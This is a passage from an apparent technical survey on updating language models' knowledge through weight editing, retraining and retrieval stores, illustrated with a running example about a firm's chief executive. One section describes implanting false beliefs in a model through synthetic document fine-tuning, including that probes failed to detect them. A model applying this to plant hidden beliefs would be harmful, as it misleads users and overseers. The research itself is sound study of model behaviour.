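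Several methods from 2026 try to make edits last. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) describes BetaEdit, which reduces the leakage caused by treating barely used directions as free to change. It also recalculates those directions as edits accumulate, to protect earlier edits too. *LOKI* (2026) uses a similar constraint without extra weights or outside memory. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) address a different problem: edited models overfit to the exact prompt used in the edit. Their method, GLIME, also replays earlier edits and trains on preferences about what the model writes. They report significantly better generalisation with no loss of general ability.

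GLIME looks like the most promising of these for practical use, because it works on the free-running text where Yang and colleagues found the failures. But *Geometry-Aware Regularization* (November 2026) still lists forgetting earlier edits and pretrained knowledge among the fundamental challenges of repeated editing.

### Facts that should change along with the edited one

If an edit lasts and the model reliably names Ben as chief executive, the model should also change its answer about who signs the firm's contracts. Researchers call such further changes ripple effects. Two well-known tests, RippleEdits by Roi Cohen and colleagues and MQuAKE by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, check facts that follow with certainty from an edit. MQuAKE uses questions that combine several facts, such as "Where was the firm's chief executive born?" Hase and colleagues cite both tests as evidence that pretrained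 models answer such questions poorly after an edit.

Many consequences of a new fact are only probable, however. Learning that someone studied architecture makes it more likely, but not certain, that they are an architect. To grade an edited model on cases like this, Hase and colleagues needed to know exactly how much its beliefs should shift, so they trained a model only on data about a world they had invented.

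They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and defined five dependencies between their properties. For example, place of education affected occupation, and place of birth affected citizenship. From these they generated 204 million tokens of text stating 100,000 true facts, with some noise, along with sentences that used "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false". They trained a model with 83 million weights on five passes through this text, and it learned more than 90% of the facts.

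Hase and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian model to the same text to supply the correct answers. It estimates a person's place of education by counting sentences, starting from one imaginary observation for every possible place. To estimate the person's occupation, it averages over the places where they might have studied:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation, given place) × P(place).

The sum is over all the places. An edit counts as a new observation with a stated weight, such as 1,000 sentences. Suppose there are only two schools, and ten sentences in the text place Grace at the first and none at the second. The probability that she attended the second is 1/12. After an edit adds 1,000 sentences for the second school, that probability is 1,001/1,012, or about 0.99. If 70% of the second school's students become politicians and 5% of the first's do, the probability that Grace is a politician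 should rise from about 0.10 to 0.69.

The researchers tested 5,000 edits, each made by fine-tuning with a rank-one change to the feed-forward matrices, a method that earlier studies had found competitive with ROME. The next table shows how often the language model's answer about a dependent fact agreed with the Bayesian model's, counting only edits after which the Bayesian model's answer changed.

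| Fact tested | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same property of another subject | 91% | 90% |
| A dependent property of another subject | 98% | 98% |

The correct answer changed and the model's answer almost never changed with it, so the drop from 97% to 1% doesn't mean that the edit erased anything. In one case, the researchers edited the model to place Grace Stone Coates at a different university, which should have made "politician" her most likely occupation instead of "Hollywood producer", but the model didn't make the switch. The failure is almost entirely under-revision, since the results for other subjects show hardly any over-revision.

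The model was tiny by current standards. It had learned to reproduce sentences containing "not" and "or", but apparently hadn't learned what those words mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model with some grasp of logic might do better. They also tested only one editing method. The experiment therefore can't establish a failure rate for today's models, but it does show that a method can score perfectly on the edited fact, leave other subjects unchanged, and still get nearly every consequence wrong.

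### Training on documents about the new fact

Training a model only on the statement that Ben is chief executive is unlikely to change its answer about contracts. A fuller approach, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains it on many documents written as if the new fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with AlphaEdit and with putting the claim in the prompt. They mostly used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and implanted 24 false facts one at a time.

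Their procedure begins with several paragraphs describing the altered world, including background and likely consequences. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, plans specific documents of each type, writes them, and criticises and revises them. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained the model on the mixture. Without the tag and the web pages, the model kept bringing up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

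One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Models trained on the documents generally used the implanted fact in tasks like these, as did models that had it in their prompt. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, despite its 94.2% on rewordings. The researchers had broken the whole description into separate edits for it, but it often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest.

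Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs by telling the model that its recent training had contained something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often abandoned beliefs that came from the prompt but kept most of those that came from documents. Letting it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before each answer made almost no difference. The exceptions were claims that clash with basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

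Of the 24 facts, the invented events from after the training cutoff are the most relevant to keeping a model current, since nothing in the weights contradicts them. The method did very well on these events, and probes trained to detect false beliefs from the model's internal activity couldn't distinguish them from genuine knowledge. But this was an easy test, because the events were plausible enough that the model often favored them even without this training. An event as surprising as a founder's sudden dismissal would be a harder and more useful test.

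It is also unclear how far the models worked out consequences for themselves. The descriptions included likely implications, and some of the documents may have stated the points that the researchers later tested. This is not a problem if the aim is a correct model, but it means that a person or another language model has to work out the consequences before training starts.

### Judging edits by the older standards

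The success postulate requires the new claim to end up among the model's beliefs. A single edit usually satisfies it, at least when the test resembles the edit. Extensionality, which requires that wording make no difference, holds only partly, because edits mostly survive rewording but can fail when the statement is reversed. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between the probability of a statement and the probability of the same statement followed by "is true" grew from 0.40 to 0.52 after editing. For example, the model could state that Grace attended a university without rating that statement as true.

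Edited models don't satisfy closure at all, which requires an agent to believe whatever follows from its beliefs. They are often inconsistent too, because the old conclusions remain alongside the new fact. A single edit comes close to satisfying vacuity, which requires new information to leave compatible beliefs alone, but thousands of edits in a row clearly don't. Early edits also fade as later, unrelated ones are made, a fault that conservative revision has in theory.

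By Doyle's test of lost support, the model should stop believing that Ana signs contracts but still believe that she may enter the building. The formulas for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit contain only facts to change and facts to preserve, with no term for which beliefs depend on which others. The belief about Ana's signature may belong to the key for "Ana", which an edit to the firm's key barely affects. A question about the firm's contracts does use the firm's key, but the search for v∗ optimized only for naming Ben as chief executive, so the model would name the right signatory only by luck.

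The null-space constraint can make this worse. If AlphaEdit's random sample of protected facts includes "Ana signs contracts", the constraint preserves a belief that should be removed. A developer could avoid this by removing all dependent facts from the sample, but that requires a list of justifications, which the weights don't contain.

Synthetic documents have a better chance on both counts. They can state that Ben now signs, that Ana still attends board meetings, and that the contracts she signed in February remain valid. They can also include the date of the change, which an ordinary edit lacks. The documents then serve the same purpose as a truth maintenance system's records, but only for the consequences their writers thought of.

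### Whether to edit at all

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argue against trusting editing as a systematic remedy for a model's factual errors. They accept that it has helped researchers understand how models work, but they worry that it encourages people to treat a model as a reliable source of facts, which it was never built to be. They would rather keep facts in documents that the model retrieves, or have it tie its statements to identifiable sources. They concede that retrieved documents may conflict with the model's weights.

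Hase and colleagues reply that models in many settings need to learn new facts over time, and that people should be able to control a model's individual beliefs. They say this control already matters for removing sensitive information. Adding a document to a store wouldn't help in that case, because the unwanted information would still be in the weights.

For keeping all of a model's knowledge up to date, the evidence favours Pinter and Elhadad. Vietnam's 2025 reform alone replaced about twice as many communes and wards as the number of edits at which AlphaEdit's scores collapsed, and almost every change affected addresses, offices or districts. The reply is stronger for a handful of very important beliefs. A developer might reasonably generate 40,000 documents to correct a dangerous error about a drug dose. Correcting 10,000 facts with the same care would take 400 million documents, which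 amounts to retraining the model.

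## Retraining the model on newer text

Retraining changes a model's beliefs by the same process that created them. The developer collects text that runs to a later date and trains the model to predict it, in one of three ways:

- Training from scratch begins with random weights and a corpus that includes the newer text.
- Continued pretraining begins with the finished weights and trains them further, usually on new text mixed with some of the old.
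- Small, frequent updates train only part of the weights each time a few new facts or documents arrive.

The main advantage of retraining over editing is that nobody has to list the facts that need correcting. But newer text doesn't simply overwrite older beliefs.

### 900 statements about Ana and 100 about Ben

Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch on text that runs to April, and 1,000 sentences in it begin "The firm's chief executive is". The 900 written before March continue with "Ana", and the 100 written since continue with "Ben". Training lowers the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the words that actually came next. If the model gives Ana a probability of p and Ben 1 − p, its loss on the name is

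L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p).

The derivative of the loss, −0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.9, so the loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model assigns Ana a probability of 90%. A model that assigned Ben 99%, as a well-informed person might in April, would have a loss of about 4.15. Next-word training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, so if it always writes the most likely name, it will write "Ana".

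Newer text changes these proportions slowly, because a new crawl of the web collects many old pages again. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used crawls from 2024 and 2025 in which only 30–40% of the web addresses had not appeared in earlier crawls.

The evidence that repetition makes models keep giving old answers is suggestive but indirect. Hossain and colleagues tested the idea only by comparing models of different sizes and families. In cases where a date in the prompt produced the newer name, they also copied one layer's activity from a run with the date into a run without it. At the best layer, this switched the answer 72–85% of the time.

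A model can also have a good sense of the date even when its facts are outdated. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* used the verb tenses of 13 models to estimate which year each one treats as the present. These estimates were off from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. Estimates based on how well the models predict dated Wikipedia text were off by 2.71 years.

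### Putting dates in the training text

Now suppose the 900 sentences begin "In February" and the 100 begin "In April". The model can reduce its loss on the name to zero by predicting "Ana" for February and "Ben" for April, so the nine-to-one ratio no longer matters. Dates remove the conflict here, as they do in the theory of belief revision.

Dates in the training text help less when a question doesn't mention one. If only half the sentences have a date, the other half contains 450 statements about Ana and 50 about Ben, so the model still answers an undated question with "Ana" 90% of the time. If every sentence has a date, the training doesn't determine how the model should answer an undated question.

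The date also has to be correct. If a crawler collects a page in April that has named Ana since January, labelling it "April" would teach the model something false.

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), which introduced the TempLAMA test, reported that training on text together with its date improved recall of facts from the training period. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, later examined when dates matter. They generated records for 25,000 invented people, whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. They then trained small models on the same records in chronological or shuffled order, with dates on all, half or none of them.

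They measured the value of a date as how much knowing it lowers the best achievable loss. For the firm, that is 0.33 when the sentences about Ana and Ben are mixed together. If the model reads all the sentences about Ana before those about Ben, knowing the date barely lowers the loss at any moment, because neighbouring sentences agree. The models trained in chronological order therefore learned to give the latest answer and did poorly on questions about earlier years, even when every record had a date.

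These models were easier to update, though. They needed 27–58% fewer training steps than the shuffled ones to learn a new fact. Zhao and Zhu predict the number of steps as

N = D / (ηA‖g‖),

where D is how far the new answer's log-probability starts behind the old one's, η is the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), ‖g‖ is the size of the initial gradient, and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. Chronological training mainly increased the gradient, so each step achieved more.

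Pure chronological order still isn't enough, because a correct update keeps the old fact along with its date. Zhao and Zhu shuffle the older records, keeping their dates, and put only the recent ones in order. A small model trained this way answered both historical and current questions well. Brief training of a similar kind raised the accuracy of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-weight model, from 42% to 98% on undated questions about current facts. The records in these experiments were much tidier than web pages.

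A larger test with real web text had a similar result. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 6 billion weights on 2.5 trillion tokens each. They trained one on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order and the other on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. The two did about equally well on general tests, but the ordered model's factual knowledge was more current, while the shuffled model did best on older facts. The different date ranges may explain some of the difference, although Fabre and colleagues compared the models only on facts up to 2024.

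### Continuing from the old weights

Training from scratch gives the developer full control over the corpus, but it repeats all the training already done on older text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that computation continued pretraining can save. They divided Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 monthly collections from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it with about 3 billion tokens for each later month, in order.

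Each update needs its own learning-rate schedule. In the simplest version, the rate rises to a peak at the start of the month and then falls along a cosine curve. The peak has to be high enough for the model to learn from the new text but low enough that it doesn't forget what it learned before. The best fixed peak was 0.0001, one-thirtieth of the peak in the initial training. Another version lowers the peak a little every month.

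The developer must also decide how much old text to mix in with the new, a practice called replay. Li and colleagues gave the current month a share α of the tokens and divided the rest equally among the earlier months. With α = 1/2, half the tokens are always new. With α = 1/t in month t, every month gets the same share, so by the hundredth month only 1% of the tokens are new.

To measure forgetting, they tested the model from each month i on unseen pages from each month j and recorded the loss Eᵢⱼ. Some months are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the loss E∗ⱼ of a reference model trained from scratch on all 114 months:

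Rᵢⱼ = Eᵢⱼ − E∗ⱼ.

The average of R over pairs where j is earlier than i measures how well the models retain old text, and the average over pairs where i = j measures how well they learn new text. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training method | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text only, with falling peaks | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
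| Half replay, with falling peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| From scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Continued training on a mix of half new and half replayed text, with learning-rate peaks that fell over time, performed about as well on older text as repeatedly retraining from scratch, and better on current text. It used 440 billion tokens, while the seven models trained from scratch used 1.16 trillion in total, or 2.6 times as many. But a developer who wanted only one up-to-date model would have used fewer tokens by training from scratch, since the last of the seven models needed 220 billion.

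Replay also brings back outdated text. Li and colleagues found that half replay improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a software library from 1995, but worsened them for PyTorch, a library from 2016. The equal-share policy was much worse for PyTorch. PyTorch didn't exist during the first few years of the crawls, so replaying those years left less training time for text that described it.

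Later work tries to use replay more efficiently. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) finds that a model keeps a substantial amount of its old knowledge with as little as 10% replay. It also describes methods in which the model generates the old text itself, which work only for knowledge the model can still produce. *When to Review* (2026) applies spaced repetition, a human study technique, by scheduling each old example according to how quickly the model is forgetting it. To keep a model current, a scheduler would also have to identify which old examples are no longer true.

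### Averages that hide lost answers

A model can keep a low loss on old web pages and still lose particular beliefs. To check individual answers, Öncel and colleagues trained six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on text from after each model's cutoff, then asked them questions drawn from daily news before and after the cutoff. The training used a single machine with eight GPUs.

On average the results were good. Five of the six models improved on the later news, and five improved on the earlier news too, probably because the recrawled pages acted as replay. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of where they had started. But the change in accuracy is only the difference between two larger numbers:

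change = share of answers gained − share of answers lost.

| Model | Gained | Lost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 |

These are percentages of all the true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff. The last column shows almost no change for Llama 3.1 8B, yet one in six of its answers had changed. Across 191 measurements with different models and settings, each extra answer gained came with about 0.6 lost. Some of this is surely noise, since a model that is partly guessing on a true-or-false question can change its answer by chance, and most of the losses on multiple-choice questions were smaller. Even so, a developer who reports only the average will miss a lot of over-revision.

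General tests can also miss factual damage. Öncel and colleagues tried nine learning rates on Gemma 3 1B. Recall of news peaked at 0.00003 and had fallen badly by 0.0003, even though general scores were still rising at that point.

The models that had already trained on the most text for their size tended to learn least, although Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. These experiments don't cover the largest commercial models, but if the pattern holds for them, they may be harder to update this way. Repeating a small corpus is also risky. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages for several passes. The model's recall fluctuated around its starting level, and its accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped immediately under all but one training strategy.

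A model can learn a new fact and still hold the old belief. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, then changed the answer in every training sentence and trained them further. The models gave the new cure when asked for it, but when asked whether each cure was correct, they often said yes to the old one as well as the new one. No training sentence had denied the old answer, and most real news doesn't explicitly deny the old fact either. A report that Ben has taken over a post may never mention Ana, who held it before him, so training text that states when her term ended would presumably help.

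Davidson and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

### Updating a small part of the weights

Continued pretraining works in large batches, so it suits monthly or yearly updates. A developer who wants to add facts as they arrive has to train on very little text at a time, and forgetting is worst in these small updates. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) also argues that replaying old text takes more computation as the store of that text grows.

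Their alternative replaces the feed-forward part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, of which the model consults only a few for each token. When a new fact arrives, a program scores every slot by

(its share of the accesses for this fact) × ln((B + 1)/(b + 1)),

where B is the number of samples of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is how many of them use the slot. A slot that accounts for 2% of the accesses but appears in every sample scores zero, because it probably does something general, such as grammar. One with 1% of the accesses that appears in only nine samples scores 0.01 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.046. The program then trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves all other weights alone.

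Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and tested it on a separate set of questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It fell by 11% with sparse updates. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models built without them, and also reports little forgetting.

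This is the most promising of the small-update methods, but the trivia facts didn't replace anything the model already believed. The scoring rule finds slots that the new sentence uses, and the old fact "Ana signs contracts" may well be stored in other slots, which the update would leave unchanged.

### Learning a fact in training or reading it in the prompt

Ordinary training has the same one-way limitation as a ROME edit. A model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", a failure Lukas Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse.

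*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning a model on facts with putting the same facts in its prompt. The study used Berglund's invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero when it had to choose the name that fitted a description. It always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences. When the researchers instead put all the training sentences in the prompt, the model got nearly every question right.

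The asymmetry comes from next-word training. Training on "The firm's chief executive is Ben" makes "Ben" more likely after a mention of the firm, but doesn't make the firm more likely after a mention of Ben, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in one direction gives the correct reverse answer no advantage over the wrong ones.

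The reversal curse now has several remedies, which mostly work by supplying the missing direction. Some reverse or reword the training sentences, and others train the model to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) finds signs that models trained to fill in hidden words still store the two directions as separate entries. If so, a later update has to change both. The curse matters less for famous facts, which appear on the web in both orders, than for facts like the name of an ordinary firm's new chief executive.

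Other inferences show a similar but smaller gap. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and tested whether it could tell how troff relate to yomp. The model did better than chance after fine-tuning on the statements, and much better when it read them in the prompt. They also built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, disguised with nonsense words. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this set, because related facts could point to the same answer. But when the training text contained only one fact about a category, the model struggled whether it was fine-tuned on the text or read it in the prompt.

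The proposed remedy uses prompting to improve training. Before training, the model reads the new documents in its prompt and writes rewordings, reversals and conclusions that connect one document with another. The developer then trains it on these along with the original documents. In the example of the firm, the model would read that Ben is chief executive and that the chief executive signs contracts, write "Ben signs the firm's contracts", and then be trained on that sentence. This closed much of the gap between training and prompting, and often did better than prompting alone. Synthetic document fine-tuning relies on the same principle, but a person or model plans the implications in advance.

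A model can also learn to write better training text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model proposes several sets of training data, a program trains a separate copy on each, and the model is rewarded for the sets that made a copy answer correctly. On a small set of visual puzzles, success rose from 20% to 72.5%. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that, to absorb a passage, the model writes statements based on it and a copy trains on them. In both cases, training puts the model's false inferences into the weights as readily as its true ones.

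### Retraining by the formal standards

Retraining comes closer to satisfying AGM's closure postulate than editing does, because people have often already written about the consequences of a change. After a well-known firm replaces its chief executive, Ana, with Ben, the new text includes interviews with Ben, filings he signed and articles about what happened to Ana. For an obscure firm, there may be only one announcement, and whether the model learns the consequences then depends on the text the developer generates.

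A model's 90% preference for Ana is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the model has only recorded how often people wrote each name. It has neither revised nor updated its beliefs. Commercial models showed the same problem when Phan and Nguyen asked them about Vietnam's provinces.

Doyle's standard is the hardest to meet. The loss has no term for dependencies between beliefs, and neither do the editing formulas. The model therefore stops believing that Ana has authority to sign only if enough text contradicts it, and keeps believing that she has the right to enter the building only if nothing in training disturbs that belief. Replay protects both beliefs equally. A developer who trains with LoRA can later remove the whole update, since the original weights are unchanged, but can't remove only the part that went wrong.

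Developers can gain more control by listing what should change and what should stay. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) combines continued pretraining with preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and includes questions about both the old fact and the new one. The score for giving the old fact when asked about the period when it was true rose from 0.782 to 0.954, while weight-editing methods reached at most 0.303. Standard preference training gave a worse overall result than continued pretraining alone, because most of the pairs differed only in style. The method only works for changes that somebody has listed, so it loses retraining's main advantage of picking up changes that nobody listed.

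*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model, describes an effort to put broad factual knowledge in the weights and leave rare and recent facts to search, instead of retraining to keep up with them. The developers looked for gaps in the model's knowledge by comparing its answers with and without search. They then checked whether the relevant pages were missing from the corpus or the model had failed to learn them.

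## Retrieving current facts when a question is asked

If a model searches for recent facts, its developer doesn't have to change the weights when Ben replaces Ana. Somebody only has to add a note about Ben's appointment to the external store that the model searches. However, the old note about Ana is usually still there, and this causes most of the difficulty.

### From a stored note to an answer

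Retrieval augmentation takes five steps:

1. **Write.** A program saves a text in the store, ideally with its source and date.
2. **Index.** A second program turns the text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Some systems index the words themselves instead.
3. **Search.** When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector too and looks for stored texts whose vectors point in nearly the same direction.
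4. **Rank.** The program orders the results by similarity, and perhaps also by date or source, and keeps the top few.
5. **Place in the prompt.** The program copies those texts into the prompt. The model that answers from them is called the reader.

### Why similarity can't pick out the current version

Suppose the store contains two notes, "Ana is the firm's chief executive" and "Ben is the firm's chief executive", and somebody asks, "Who is the firm's chief executive now?" One simple measure of similarity divides the number of words two texts share by the square root of the product of their lengths in words. Each note has six words and shares five of them with the seven-word question, so both notes score 5/√(6 × 7), or about 0.77.

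The notes differ only in the name, which the question leaves out. Vectors that capture meaning have the same problem, so tiny, irrelevant differences between "Ana" and "Ben" determine which note comes first. The word "now" doesn't help because neither note contains a date.

Murshed built StaleBench to measure how often search ranks an outdated statement first. It contains 892 changing facts, with 424 used to tune the methods and 468 to test them. A program added statements to a store in chronological order, with the year stored as a label outside the text, and then asked for the current value of each fact. Plain similarity search ranked an outdated statement first on 53.0% of the test questions and the current one first on 46.4%. BM25, a standard keyword search, ranked an outdated statement first on 59.2%.

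One remedy that takes little compute is to re-rank the two most similar statements so that the newer one comes first. This raised the share of questions with the current statement first from 46.4% to 92.5%. In the example, Ben's note would move above Ana's, but the reader would still see both. In StaleBench, the top five results contained both a current and an outdated version on 97.4% of questions, the same as before re-ranking.

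### The same first result, very different answers

Murshed then gave the top five statements to two reader models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, without showing them the years. Without any retrieved text, the models answered only 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions correctly, respectively, so they relied mostly on the statements when they had them. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Store | Current version first | Both versions in top five | Qwen2.5 correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
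|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 |
| Similarity search, re-ranked by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| Subject matching, keeps every version | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 |
| Subject matching, keeps only the latest | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 |

Re-ranking made Qwen2.5 much less accurate, even though it ranked the right statement first for twice as many questions. The order of the statements seems to be part of the reason. When Murshed reversed the order of the five statements, re-ranking scored 13.9 points above plain search instead of 22.9 below it.

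The stores in the last two rows both identify the subject of the question and list the newest statement about it first, and they returned the same first statement for all 468 questions. They differ only in the next four results, but reader accuracy differed by 65.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 29.5 points for GLM-4.6. A developer who checked only the first result would rate the two stores equal.

Showing the year beside each statement almost closed the gap. Qwen2.5 then scored 98.3% with either store, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7% with one and 97.2% with the other. Including dates in the prompt is a very easy fix if the dates are right.

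Telling a model which statements are newer doesn't always help, though. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Each prompt contained four statements, including the current one. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version lowered accuracy on 74 questions from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. On a related set of 100 questions, raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the current statement was always included.

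The "current" facts in that test were made up, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The outdated versions often matched what the models had learned in training, which probably made them harder to reject.

### Deciding that two statements concern the same fact

To keep only the latest version of a fact, a store has to detect when a new note updates an old one. Suppose the first note names Ana as chief executive of Harbour Lane Logistics, and a later one reads "Ben now runs Harbour". A person would easily connect the two, but a program may file them as separate facts and keep both.

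Murshed measured the drop in performance by shortening the names in every statement after the first, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". The table shows how often each method ranked the current version first.

| How the store matches statements | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Exact match with a list of full names | 97.2 | 16.9 |
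| Approximate spelling match | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Approximate spelling match, also applied to the question | 98.9 | 83.1 |
| Table of known short names, also applied to the question | 99.4 | 91.2 |
| Perfect matching of stored statements | 97.9 | 82.7 |

Exact matching looked almost perfect until the names changed, after which it matched only the first statement about each subject and left the later ones scattered across the store. Approximate matching compares three-letter sequences, so "Ebrard" still resembles "Marcelo Ebrard". Applying approximate matching to the question as well added nearly 12 points, because similarity search often failed to connect a full name in the question with a short one in the store. This also explains how approximate matching could slightly beat perfect matching, which Murshed applied only to the stored statements.

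Matching questions to facts is probably harder in real stores than in StaleBench, where every question used the full name and the matcher had a list containing every subject. Identifying the subject in StaleBench was also nearly enough to identify the fact. In the firm's records, however, "Ana is chief executive" and "Ana is on the board" are different facts about the same person. A store that treated them as versions of one fact could over-revise by deleting her board seat when she stepped down as chief executive.

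Some facts also have several correct values at once. If Ben joins the pay committee, the note about Ana's membership should stay. In a larger test that allowed such facts, a store with room for one statement per fact kept 89.0% of the valid values, compared with 94.0% for a store that kept everything and favoured recent statements.

### Overwriting, invalidating and recording two dates

When a store finds a match, it can overwrite the old statement. In the example, it deletes the note about Ana and saves the one about Ben. The reader can no longer confuse the two, but the store can't show who ran the firm in February. If the match was a mistake, the old note is lost.

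The alternative is to keep the old note but mark it as invalid. Answers about the present should then be based only on valid notes, while answers about the past can be based on both kinds. Someone can also restore a note that the program marked by mistake, much as a truth maintenance system can bring back a belief whose justification it has kept.

Marking old facts as outdated only helps if the search uses the marks. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system for AI agents, on 150 facts, and it marked the old version in 157 of 179 changes. But its default search did not use the marks, and it ranked the current version first on only 34.7% of questions. Ranking valid records first raised this to 83.3%, and the accuracy of the model answering from the retrieved records rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

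*A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026) describes a program that labels each record as current, historical or part of a transition, and includes those labels in the prompt. The program also links old records to their replacements and works out whether the question concerns the present or the past. Adding it to Graphiti raised accuracy on questions about changed facts from 48% to 72%. The gains varied with the memory system and the measure used, so the labels help most where the right evidence already reaches the model answering the question.

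A model that controls deletion can remove the wrong facts. In a method called ERASE, a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five stored facts nearest to a new one. With GLM-4.6 as the model, Murshed's version put the current fact first on 95.3% of questions. With Qwen2.5 14B, it did so on 85.3%, and for 13.3% of facts the search found no version at all. The smaller model had deleted facts about subjects that the new statement didn't mention.

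Marking a fact invalid also doesn't record when it stopped being true. A more complete record includes both when the fact held and when the store recorded it. Database researchers call such records bitemporal, and Murshed describes invalidation in Zep, a product that uses Graphiti, this way. For example, if Ana has been chief executive since 2020 and Ben replaces her on 1 March, but the store doesn't record the change until 5 March, a bitemporal record includes both March dates.

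| Claim | Held from | Held until | Recorded | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is chief executive | 2020 | – | 10 January | 5 March |
| Ana is chief executive | 2020 | 1 March | 5 March | – |
| Ben is chief executive | 1 March | – | 5 March | – |

Suppose an assistant sent Ana a contract on 3 March, and in April somebody wants to know why. A program can find out who was chief executive on 3 March by checking the rows that are still not withdrawn, and it gets Ben. It can find out what the store contained on 3 March by checking the rows recorded by then and not withdrawn by then, and it gets Ana. The assistant used its records correctly, but the store had not yet received the news that Ben was chief executive.

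The four kinds of store would support these answers in April:

| Store | Chief executive now | Chief executive in February | Name in the store on 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both notes, without dates | Ana or Ben | Ana or Ben | Unknown |
| Overwrites the old note | Ben | Unknown | Unknown |
| Marks the old note invalid | Ben | Probably Ana | Unknown |
| Records two kinds of date | Ben | Ana | Ana |

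The two dates also let the store distinguish revision from update in the formal sense. The change on 5 March is an update, so the store replaces Ana's open-ended row with one that ends on 1 March. If Ana turned out never to have been chief executive, the store would make a revision by withdrawing her row without replacing it.

They also prevent a ranking mistake. If a colleague uploaded a January press release in April, a program that ranked by upload date would put Ana first again.

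### Old pages in live web search

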